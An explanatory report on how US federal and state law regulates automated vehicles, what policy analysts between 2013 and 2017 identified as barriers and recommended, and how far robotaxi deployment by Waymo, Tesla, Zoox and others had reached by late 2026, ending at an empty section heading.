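# Federal policy barriers to self-driving vehicles in the United States, and the recommendations made to remove them

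## How the United States regulates cars and drivers

An automated vehicle, or self-driving vehicle, is a motor vehicle that can do all of the driving under specified conditions without needing a human to supervise it. Some already carry paying passengers as robotaxis in cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. They operate under laws and regulations that Congress, federal agencies and the states wrote for cars with human drivers. Between 2013 and 2017, policy analysts in and around Washington argued that parts of this law, and some gaps in it, hindered the deployment of self-driving vehicles, and they recommended federal remedies. Judging their case requires knowing that the federal government generally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers.

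The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT), is the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety. It describes how much of the driving a vehicle does using a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body formerly named the Society of Automotive Engineers. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) defines the levels by how the human and the vehicle divide the driving. At Level 0, the human does all of it. At Level 1, the vehicle sometimes helps with part of the task, and at Level 2 it performs parts of the task itself while the human keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the vehicle also monitors the road in some circumstances, but the human must take back control when the system signals. At Level 4, the human doesn't have to take over, but the system works only in certain places and conditions.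 Level 5 has no such limits, and no company yet sells a Level 5 vehicle.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A car that keeps its distance from the car ahead and centers itself in its lane is at Level 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example, and the person behind the wheel remains the driver. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody in the front seat is at Level 4 and is an automated vehicle. Level 3 fits neither group well, because the person may stop watching the road but must remain available to drive.

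### The car and the driver

The federal government sets and enforces safety standards for new vehicles and their equipment, and manages recalls nationwide. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules for insurance and liability. They can also choose to inspect vehicles.

If a car runs a red light and hits another because its brakes were badly designed, NHTSA, a federal agency, can make the manufacturer recall every car with the same brakes. If the driver was looking at a phone, the state handles the matter. A police officer writes the ticket, the licensing office may suspend the license, and state law determines who pays for the damage. The two systems seldom conflict because the federal government regulates the vehicle and the state regulates the driver.

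An automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do the driving, is part of the vehicle, but it also does the job for which states license people. Under DOT's 2026 strategy, NHTSA will continue to regulate it as motor vehicle equipment, according to the trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA wrote that its work would come to include tasks similar to "licensing" a driver who is not human, but it largely kept the existing division between federal and state regulation. It urged the states to let DOT alone regulate how the technology performs, and suggested that for traffic law they might treat the system itself as the "driver" at Levels 3 to 5.

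Federal and state authority still overlap. When an automated vehicle runs a red light, it commits a traffic offense, but the cause may be a software fault shared by every other vehicle in the fleet. DOT released a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the strategy treats a traffic violation as possible evidence of a safety defect, which NHTSA may then pursue, but does not propose to change the division of federal and state authority. AASHTO, the association of state transportation officials, and allied groups hold that vehicle safety should stay a federal duty and that states and localities should remain the main authorities on the rules of the road, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

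Where NHTSA has issued a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law bars states from having their own standard for that aspect unless it is identical. Lawyers call this preemption. NHTSA has issued no standard for how well an automated driving system drives, so no federal standard displaces state standards on that point. Congress has repeatedly debated bills to change this.

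### NHTSA's powers

NHTSA has four main tools for dealing with new technology. The broadest is the power to write Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding rules on how new vehicles must be built and perform. They cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and much else, and the agency credits the technologies behind them with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. By statute, a standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms. It is easy to write an objective standard for stopping distance but hard to write one for good judgment at a busy junction.

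To adopt or change a standard, NHTSA must publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule, and this process is slow. The Congressional Research Service counted one final rule on automated vehicle technologies since NHTSA began evaluating such rules in 2018, and ten more in preparation as of March 2026. NHTSA announced only that month that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving systems (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026).

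A letter of interpretation is quicker. A company asks what an existing standard means for its design, and the agency's chief counsel replies. In its guide *Understanding NHTSA's Regulatory Tools*, NHTSA set itself a target of 60 days for simple questions about automated driving and 90 days for harder ones, provided that the request appears to improve safety. A letter may explain a standard but may not change its substance. Even so, NHTSA conceded in a later notice that one earlier interpretation had imposed "major design restrictions". It required a manufacturer to meet each standard and also to design the vehicle so that the agency could carry out every step of every official test on it.

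NHTSA may also grant an exemption, which temporarily allows the sale or operation of vehicles that do not meet a standard. The limit is normally 2,500 vehicles a year per maker. NHTSA warns in its guide that exemptions are not meant for companies that merely find a standard inconvenient.

The remaining tool, enforcement, has the widest reach. NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle violates a standard. It can also order one when a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the part. This second power is the important one for automated driving because there is no standard for driving skill. A complaint, a police report or a notice from the manufacturer may start the process. The agency gathers information and may open an investigation, which generally lasts 4 to 18 months. If a recall follows, the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the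 remedy. It can sometimes repair software defects over the air.

NHTSA's enforcement depends on learning about problems. Before 2021, it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, through press reports, police referrals or voluntary reports from companies. Its 2021 Standing General Order required specified companies to report such crashes. Between June 2025, when the latest version of the order took effect, and the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. These totals cannot be used to calculate crash rates because they do not include miles driven. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

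### Certification by the manufacturer

None of these powers lets NHTSA approve a car before it goes on sale. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the agency's founding statute, relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard and then sells it. NHTSA later tests vehicles picked from the fleet and acts if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect. A manufacturer has to consult the agency in advance only if its design will not comply with a standard, or if it is unsure whether the design will comply.

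In the European Union, a manufacturer needs government approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle, whereas an American manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and can be held responsible for them later. The European manufacturer submits the new type to a national approval authority, and a designated testing body carries out or witnesses the required tests. If the type passes, the authority grants an approval that the other member states recognize, and the manufacturer certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

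If a company puts an automated driving system into an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, the car still meets the federal standards, which contain no test of how the computer drives. NHTSA stated in 2016 that there was then "no specific federal legal barrier" to selling such a vehicle. The federal barrier arises when the designer removes the wheel and pedals, so complaints that federal law blocked self-driving cars mostly do not apply to cars of conventional design.

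Self-certification lets a new technology reach the road without waiting for officials who may not yet know how to test it. It also means that no federal official checks whether the system can drive before it enters public traffic, and a recall can happen only after someone notices a fault.

The two traditions have moved somewhat closer. On June 24, 2026, the United States voted with Europe, China and Japan for a United Nations global technical regulation on automated driving systems. NHTSA had sought comments on a draft of the regulation that required a manufacturer to produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Such requirements would bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA put them into its own rules. Meanwhile, DOT is trying to persuade foreign markets to recognize self-certification.

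### Rules and guidance

Most of what the federal government has published on automated vehicles is guidance, meaning nonbinding recommendations to companies or states. The 2016 policy described its advice to manufacturers as "not mandatory", and DOT's strategy of September 2026 creates no new obligations. Rules, such as safety standards, do bind companies, and breaking one can lead to a recall or a civil penalty.

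In 2016 NHTSA said it chose guidance over rulemaking to get a first framework out quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reported that Congress and regulators generally recognized that the ordinary process is long and could hold back innovation. But companies do not have to follow guidance. Since 2017 NHTSA has invited developers to publish voluntary assessments of their own safety measures. By March 2026, 33 companies had supplied one, and the public could read 24 of them.

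A letter that NHTSA sent to developers of driverless systems on July 8, 2026, shows how guidance and enforcement interact. The agency wrote that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the letter set no performance standard and named no company. NHTSA called the developers to meetings, asked them to bring solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those who failed to act. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would replace this pressure with fixed duties, including an emergency hotline that operators must answer within 30 seconds or face civil penalties.

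### Testing only, 2013 to 2015

States had begun passing laws on self-driving vehicles before NHTSA first took a public position on them in May 2013. *NHTSA Maps Strategies for Driverless Car Safety* (2013), published on the car-shopping site Cars.com, reported that Nevada, California and Florida had such laws and that other states were considering them. Google and several carmakers were testing prototypes on public roads, mostly in California, with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. Both states and companies had asked NHTSA how to test the vehicles safely.

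NHTSA responded with its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, which used its own scale of automation from 0 to 4. At the top level, "full self-driving automation", the vehicle handles an entire trip and the driver is not expected to be available. NHTSA knew of no such vehicle. It advised states not to permit self-driving vehicles except for testing, saying that the technology had not yet been shown to be sophisticated or safe enough for general use. It said that states that permitted other uses anyway should at least require a licensed driver to be in the driver's seat and available at all times.

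The advice on testing was that states should create a special license or endorsement for test drivers, conditional on training or experience with the vehicle. Companies should certify that a vehicle had covered a certain number of miles without incident before it went onto public roads, and tell the state in what conditions they meant to test. They should report crashes, near crashes, and every time the system prompted the driver to take over because it had failed or could not handle the situation.

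NHTSA did not want the states to write technical safety standards, and it declined to write any itself. It argued that detailed regulation was not yet feasible at the state or federal level, and that premature rules could end up "putting the brakes on" better safety technology. It proposed research instead and hoped to finish the first phase of work on performance requirements within four years, but the program had no separate funding.

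States were free to ignore this federal advice, but it carried some weight. Insurance Journal reported in November 2015 that California's transportation agency had read the statement as a call for caution. The state's rules for moving from tests to public use were then most of a year overdue. Insurance Journal attributed the delay to concerns such as how to prove the technology safe, so the federal advice was at most one influence among several. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, praised California's motor vehicle department for taking its time and urged it not to give in to corporate pressure. Google wanted to offer the cars to the public once it judged them safe. It also argued that when a car could drive as safely as a person, the wheel and pedals should be removed so that passengers could not interfere.

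### The change of stance

By then DOT was already reconsidering the 2013 statement. A spokeswoman said that month that "breathtaking progress" had made it outdated, and that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had ordered NHTSA to update it.

NHTSA published the update, little more than a page long, in January 2016. The agency wrote that widespread deployment of partially and fully automated vehicles was nearly feasible (NHTSA, 2016), and it did not repeat its advice against public use. It said that within six months it would propose best practices for industry on the safe operation of fully autonomous vehicles, and a model policy that states could follow for both testing and deployment. Both appeared that September, about two months late, in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*.

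NHTSA also promised to make more use of interpretations and exemptions to bring safety innovations forward faster, and it encouraged manufacturers to apply for exemptions so that they could test fleets of fully autonomous vehicles on the road. But the agency now wrote that its existing authority was "likely insufficient to meet the needs of the time", and it committed to finding out whether that authority needed updating.

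## What policy analysts found and recommended, 2013 to 2017

As NHTSA revised its advice between 2013 and 2016, analysts at universities, think tanks and government bodies made their own lists of the barriers to self-driving vehicles in the United States. Their lists had much in common. They disagreed mostly about remedies, especially whether government should act before the vehicles had harmed anyone.

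### The reports and how the analysts worked

The earliest of these reports, *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), came out of a graduate student research competition at the Eno Center for Transportation, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington. Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman of the University of Texas at Austin reviewed published research, consulted experts and estimated the vehicles' value to the country. They focused more on what might deter buyers and regulators than on whether the technology would work. A revised version appeared under the same main title in the journal *Transportation Research Part A* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2015).

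RAND, a nonprofit research institution, published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), a guide for policymakers by James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra, Karlyn Stanley and colleagues. They surveyed the technology and the state laws and interviewed people with a stake in both. They concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but wanted more research on how much of the benefit would go to the vehicle's user and how much to everyone else.

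Thierer and Hagemann wrote *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* (2014) for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. They gathered no new data, but argued from the history of technology and other people's estimates that government should mostly leave developers alone.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know whether a donor could usefully fund the field. For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), its staff read several reports and spoke with Fagnant and Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford. GiveWell's *A conversation with Bryant Walker Smith on April 11, 2014* records Smith's views.

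In 2015 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, published *Self-Driving Cars: Mapping Access to a Technology Revolution*, on what the vehicles could offer people whose disabilities prevent them from driving. DOT released its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* in September 2016. The Eno Center returned to the subject in 2017 with *Beyond Speculation*, an action plan for federal, state and local policymakers.

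Congress had meanwhile ordered its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review DOT's readiness. GAO's *Automated Vehicles* (2017) draws on literature from 2014 onward and interviews with 27 organizations and experts: ten companies and industry groups, seven government bodies, six academics and four safety organizations. GAO chose them to get a wide range of opinion and warned that the results do not generalize. The interviews took place before DOT replaced its 2016 policy in September 2017, so the interviewees could not comment on the new one.

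### The barriers

Fagnant and Kockelman named six barriers: cost, licensing, liability, security, privacy and a lack of research. Cost was the most obvious barrier. The laser sensor on the roof of a Google test car cost $70,000, and one engineer they consulted estimated that the technology for most automated vehicles cost over $100,000. America's best-selling cars then had sticker prices between $16,000 and $27,000. The engineer expected mass production to cut the added cost to between $25,000 and $50,000, and did not expect it to fall to $10,000 for at least ten years. In a 2012 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, 37% of people said they would definitely or probably choose self-driving capability in their next car. The share fell to 20% when the firm gave a price of $3,000.

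Fagnant and Kockelman used "licensing" to mean a state's permission to test or operate self-driving vehicles. Nevada's original law gave its motor vehicle department 23 lines of definitions and broad guidance, while California's was six pages long. Fagnant and Kockelman feared that a manufacturer might have to meet 50 different sets of requirements if every state set its own.

Policy analysts worried that courts would hold a computer to a stricter liability standard than a human driver. Courts don't usually blame a driver who makes a poor split-second choice when an animal jumps into the road. A computer with several sensors might have chosen better, so a court might ask why it didn't. A stricter standard would raise prices, and fewer people could afford the vehicles.

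The analysts' worst case for security was a virus that spreads unnoticed through the national fleet for a week, then makes every automated vehicle in use accelerate to 70 miles an hour and veer left. They thought good defenses would make such an attack difficult but not impossible. On privacy, nobody had settled who would own the records of people's trips, who could see them and for what purpose. As for research, planners were designing roads for 20 or 30 years ahead without any forecast, with dates, of how fast the vehicles would spread.

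They made three recommendations:

1. The federal government should pay for more research on how the vehicles would affect the transportation system, since companies were already paying to develop the vehicles themselves.
2. DOT should help write national guidelines that states could use for licensing.
3. Federal and state governments should settle standards for liability, security and data privacy, including federal limits on what data companies may share and with whom.

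In 2013, cost was already a barrier for buyers, while conflicting state rules, ruinous lawsuits and mass hacking were mostly problems that analysts expected in the future. Smith told GiveWell in April 2014 that state rules differed but did not yet conflict in any important way. RAND also warned of a patchwork of state rules, but doubted that states needed special laws when nobody could buy a self-driving vehicle and nobody had reported a problem with those being tested.

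The six barriers do not include the federal safety standards for vehicle design. In 2013, developers were testing converted conventional cars, which the standards did not obstruct. A year later, Thierer and Hagemann touched on the standards in a footnote about carmakers who wanted NHTSA to revise its mirror requirement. By 2017, GAO found broad agreement among companies, officials, academics and safety groups that the standards would need some changes, partly because they assume a human driver. The standards had become a more important barrier as companies planned vehicles without driver controls.

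Analysts also raised concerns about the driving itself. RAND pointed out that a person who has been doing something else may need to take over within seconds, and that research on distracted driving gave reason to doubt that people could do so safely. GAO asked how strictly the vehicles should obey the law, such as whether a computer may cross a double yellow line to get around a work zone, as a human driver will.

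The table compares the four reports that deal with most of the barriers.

| Barrier | Fagnant and Kockelman, 2013 | RAND, 2014 | Thierer and Hagemann, 2014 | GAO, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the technology | A key obstacle | Best mix of sensors and price still unclear | Will fall as the market grows | Outside its scope |
| Federal safety standards | Not listed | Regulations and voluntary standards will both matter | Some rules already out of date | Need changes because they assume a human driver |
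| Proof of safety | No standard for acceptance | Safe failure and human takeover still difficult | Learn by trial and error | Complexity strains existing safety programs |
| Differing state rules | Write federal guidelines | Patchwork possible, and state laws perhaps unnecessary | Congress may need to override some state laws | Federal and state roles unclear |
| Liability | Set standards | Manufacturers' exposure may delay adoption | Leave it to the courts | Fault may be hard to trace |
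| Roads and vehicle radio | Not listed | Sharing the radio band might slow development | Free up spectrum and avoid mandates | Good markings help, and larger changes are uncertain |
| Security | Set standards | Guard against malicious software | Leave it mainly to manufacturers | Not one of its four main areas |
| Privacy and data | Set federal limits on sharing | Ownership and privacy unsettled | Voluntary practices, and warrants for police | Ownership and access unclear |
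| Research and planning | Fund more research | Measure who gains and who pays | Private research will move faster | DOT has no comprehensive plan |

### What the vehicles might be worth

The case for removing any of these barriers depends on what the country loses by waiting. Fagnant and Kockelman tried to estimate this loss by calculating the savings when automated vehicles made up 10%, 50% and 90% of the market. They assumed that the technology would improve and its price would fall from one stage to the next.

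At 10%, or about 12.7 million vehicles, each one saves the country $2,000 a year. Of this, $1,320 comes from less congestion, $430 from fewer crashes and $250 from cheaper parking. The saving continues for the vehicle's life of 15 years, but a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The authors therefore discounted future savings by 10% a year. The $2,000 saved in the first year counts as $1,818, and the $2,000 saved in the fifteenth counts as only $479. All 15 years together come to

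$2,000 × (1 − 1.10⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.10 = $2,000 × 7.606 ≈ $15,210.

The technology adds $10,000 to the price of the car, leaving a net benefit of about $5,210 per vehicle. The same method gives the results for the later stages.

| Per vehicle | 10% of the market | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash savings a year | $430 | $770 | $960 |
| Congestion savings a year | $1,320 | $590 | $550 |
| Parking savings a year | $250 | $250 | $250 |
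| Total a year | $2,000 | $1,610 | $1,760 |
| Value over 15 years | $15,210 | $12,250 | $13,390 |
| Added price | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Net benefit | $5,210 | $7,250 | $10,390 |

(The authors' own table gives the 90% total as $1,670, but its parts add up to $1,760, and only that figure yields their net benefit.)

Nationally, annual savings rise from about $25 billion at 10% to $201 billion at 90%, and the number of lives saved each year rises from 1,100 to 21,700. These figures include only economic costs such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars. Adding the value that people place on avoiding pain and death raises the annual saving at 10% to $2,960 per vehicle and the net benefit to $12,510.

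The crash savings at 10% assume that an automated vehicle has half as many crashes as an ordinary one. The authors reasoned that over 40% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue, which do not affect a computer, and that a computer would also break fewer traffic laws. This reasoning is a fair guide to how many crashes a perfect driver might avoid, but not to how many new ones a computer would cause. The authors simply assumed that malfunctions would be rare.

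Even so, the result at 10% depends much less on crashes than on congestion. If the vehicles cut crashes by a quarter instead of half, the net benefit would drop from $5,210 to about $3,580. If they did not reduce congestion, there would be a net loss of about $4,830. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that, with one vehicle in ten automated, delays would fall by 15% on freeways and 5% on other main roads, partly because of a form of cruise control in which cars exchange messages by radio. RAND judged the overall effect on congestion uncertain, because people who find travel easier may travel more. Fagnant and Kockelman allowed for this in part by assuming that each automated vehicle would cover 20% more miles than an ordinary one, but they left out much of the further traffic that freer roads might attract.

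Other choices made the estimate more cautious. The federal government normally discounts such projects at 7% a year, and at that rate the net benefit would be about $8,220. The estimate also excluded the value of new mobility for people who cannot drive, the subject of the National Council on Disability's report. However, it also left out the jobs that taxi and truck drivers might lose.

Most of the benefit would go to people other than the buyer, because smoother traffic helps everyone on the road. The paper calculated the buyer's own return separately, starting with half off a $1,000 insurance bill and 13% off $2,400 of fuel. Those savings come to $812 a year, or about $6,180 over the life of the car, so a buyer who gained nothing else would lose money by paying $10,000. The purchase starts to make sense for someone who also saves on parking or values the free time. RAND estimated the harm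 that a driver does to other people, through congestion, crashes and the like, at about 13 cents a mile, or $1,300 over 10,000 miles. A buyer has little reason to count that harm, so RAND called for research into the right mix of taxes and subsidies.

In a preprint of the 2015 version, Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that a shared automated vehicle would serve ten times as many trips as a private one, rather than five times as many. With that assumption, fewer vehicles produce nearly the same national benefit, so the annual saving at 10% rises to $2,110 per vehicle and the net benefit to $6,050.

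Other analysts soon repeated Fagnant and Kockelman's estimate. Thierer and Hagemann reprinted the table and listed a 35% cut in freeway congestion among the benefits at 50% adoption, although the estimate had assumed that cut. Open Philanthropy cited savings of roughly $100 billion and 10,000 lives a year, and noted that it had not checked them. Neither report is independent evidence for the estimate. Thierer and Hagemann also cited a much larger independent estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley, which expected savings of $1.3 trillion a year. That total included $507 billion from higher productivity, which Fagnant and Kockelman's national figures omit.

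### Guidance, approval or permission

Fagnant and Kockelman wanted federal guidance first, modeled on the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal handbook on signs, signals and road markings that every state adopts with a few changes. Under similar guidelines for automated vehicles, a manufacturer would face one detailed set of national requirements and a handful of local ones. Fagnant and Kockelman also advised policymakers to consider the harm that excessive caution could do.

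DOT's 2016 policy adopted much of this approach. It had four parts: guidance for manufacturers, including a 15-point safety assessment that NHTSA asked them to submit; a model policy for the states; a description of NHTSA's existing powers; and a discussion of new powers it might need. One option in the last part was to replace self-certification with NHTSA approval before sale.

Approval would let officials stop a dangerous system before it reached the public, but they would need a test, and nobody had agreed on one. In 2014, Smith described general uncertainty about how safe the vehicles had to be and how anyone could demonstrate it. In 2017, some people GAO interviewed suggested independent third-party testing or common test standards, while the developers wanted to keep the existing system. DOT's replacement policy of September 2017 offered voluntary guidance and technical help for the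 states and dropped the discussion of new powers.

Thierer and Hagemann rejected advance approval on principle. They defended "permissionless innovation", which means that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models. In their view, government should intervene early only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention poses a serious and immediate threat to the public. They contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which they defined as restricting an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm.

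Thierer and Hagemann took their main argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people find out what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If people may try only what they already know to be harmless, they can try nothing new. If the rules make trials more expensive, people will attempt fewer of them, and existing dangers will last longer. Crashes on American roads killed 33,561 people in 2012, or about 92 a day, and Thierer and Hagemann weighed every delay in replacing human drivers against those deaths.

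The comparison favors early deployment only if the vehicles are safer than the people they replace, or soon will be. Thierer and Hagemann thought a computer would inevitably react better than the average driver, and noted that Google's cars had covered more than 700,000 miles without a crash. That record was encouraging but limited evidence, since a study GAO later cited estimated that proving safety would take millions of miles. A bad trial could also set the technology back. Smith pointed out that quick deployment might save lives but might also provoke a backlash after a crash.

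Thierer and Hagemann's opponents also did not go as far as the pair's definition of precaution suggests. Fagnant and Kockelman did not ask manufacturers to prove that the vehicles would do no harm. NHTSA's 2013 advice against public use came closer to precaution, but Thierer and Hagemann praised the agency for declining to set technical standards.

Thierer and Hagemann also accepted that some vehicles would hurt people, and relied on the courts to respond. They expected judges to adapt product liability law case by case, as courts had for earlier technologies, and thought the prospect of paying damages would encourage manufacturers to be careful. RAND was less sure that this would work smoothly, because automation might shift so much liability from drivers to manufacturers that companies would hold back vehicles that were good for society. It considered several legal protections for manufacturers,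 but found drawbacks in each and was not certain that manufacturers needed any. Thierer and Hagemann regarded such protection as a last resort.

The two sides disagreed less in practice than in principle. Thierer and Hagemann wanted new law where government itself was the threat, and proposed that police should need a warrant to obtain data from cars. They also conceded that Congress might have to override some conflicting state laws on data. RAND advised state lawmakers to hold off for the time being, and Thierer and Hagemann quoted that advice with approval. The two sides still disagreed about what should happen before a serious crash. Fagnant and Kockelman wanted governments to settle the main standards early so that investors would know which rules would apply, whereas Thierer and Hagemann expected early standards to be wrong.

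### Whether anyone was neglecting the problem

Open Philanthropy found that automated vehicles already received roughly as much money and attention as their importance warranted. Companies had good commercial reasons to develop the technology and to lobby for laws that would let them use it. States were already writing rules that were generally in the public interest. Urban planners had been slow to notice the technology but were catching up. The organization decided that its money would probably do more good elsewhere.

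Open Philanthropy stated "very limited confidence" in this judgment, and the evidence was thin. Fagnant, one of the two people it consulted, had also helped write the benefit estimate it used. His report had called for more federal research money, yet he told Open Philanthropy that he could have continued his own work at a nonprofit or research institute if he had not gone into academia. The two positions are compatible, because a field can have enough money to employ a good researcher and still have important questions unanswered.

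Smith identified gaps that companies had no reason to fill. Nevada's entry requirements in effect kept out small firms, on the theory that large ones had more to lose and would take more care. Smith thought this appropriate while safety remained so uncertain, but saw a risk of excluding smaller innovators. Cities lacked the money and political will to try out driverless shuttles. Nobody was pressing for rules to suit unusual designs, such as automated versions of the slow, golf-cart-like vehicles common in retirement communities.

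In 2017 GAO found that DOT had issued guidance, investigated defects and funded research, but had no comprehensive plan with clear goals, a timetable and a way to measure progress. DOT had recently formed a group to lead its policy on automation, but had not announced in detail what the group would do or when. GAO therefore could not tell whether the department's efforts adequately addressed the problems that GAO's interviewees had described. Its only recommendation was that DOT write a comprehensive plan, and DOT agreed.

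## How far deployment has got, compared with the forecasts

In *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), Fagnant and Kockelman thought that automated vehicles might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025, and they mostly had in mind cars that people would buy. By December 2026, people in at least 15 American metropolitan areas could ride in automated vehicles, but they hired them by the trip from fleet operators.

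### Waymo

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest service. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It then announced a service in Las Vegas, its first in Nevada (KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five existing markets (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

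Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg compiled approximate figures for each city, which *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reprinted. The table adds them up by state.

| State | Cities | Waymo vehicles, September 2026 | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego | Over 2,100 | Over 500 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
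| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | Over 450 | Over 310 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Over 250 | 210 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Tennessee | Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Colorado | Denver | Dozens | 60 |

That makes at least 3,800 vehicles, more than half of them in California. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had reached 4,000 by October and that Waymo planned to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have required Waymo to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

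The best figures on rides come from California, where companies must report their activity every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that regulates passenger services. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But growth since the spring has been modest. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. Ridership was weak in July and August, and Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second.

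Herger estimated about 4 million rides a month nationwide, starting from a figure of 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. The national estimate is probably too high, because all of California averaged only 1.36 million a month in the third quarter. If Waymo's vehicles elsewhere were as busy as its California fleet in September, the national total was nearer 2.8 million.

### Tesla and Zoox

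Tesla's figures are harder to interpret because the company has offered two services under one name. Some of its cars carry an employee who monitors the system, and only the cars without one are automated vehicles.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with monitors on board, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had planned to have 500 cars by the end of 2025. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports that in June 2026 Tesla's unsupervised service covered the whole Austin area with only about 20 cars. At that time, the Texas motor vehicle department listed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 from Waymo.

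Tesla has grown quickly since then, though it is hard to say by how much. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company announced on September 3 that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Later that month, only eight of its vehicles were active in Austin during one week, according to *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026). In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not make clear whether they included supervised driving. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, using a count by an independent website, Robotaxi Tracker, based on public data and sightings. That count does not show how many vehicles are on the road on a given day. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

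Amazon's Zoox builds a carriage-like vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2026, days after NHTSA allowed it to operate commercially, Zoox announced its first paid rides, in Las Vegas, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). In September it began serving the city's airport, the first airport it has served, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Its rides in San Francisco were still free that month, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

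### Argo AI and Cruise

Two of Waymo's best-funded rivals have closed. One was Argo AI, whose main backers were Ford and Volkswagen. In May 2022 it began driving in Miami and Austin with nobody behind the wheel, and five months later the two carmakers shut it down. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver assistance, saying that profitable, fully automated vehicles at scale were a long way off.

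General Motors' subsidiary Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in November 2021 for permission to run a commercial driverless service. The permission took effect on June 2, 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country.

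A regulator's order, issued after a serious crash, began the decline of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. More than a year later, in December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise for commercial reasons, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

### Fleets instead of private cars

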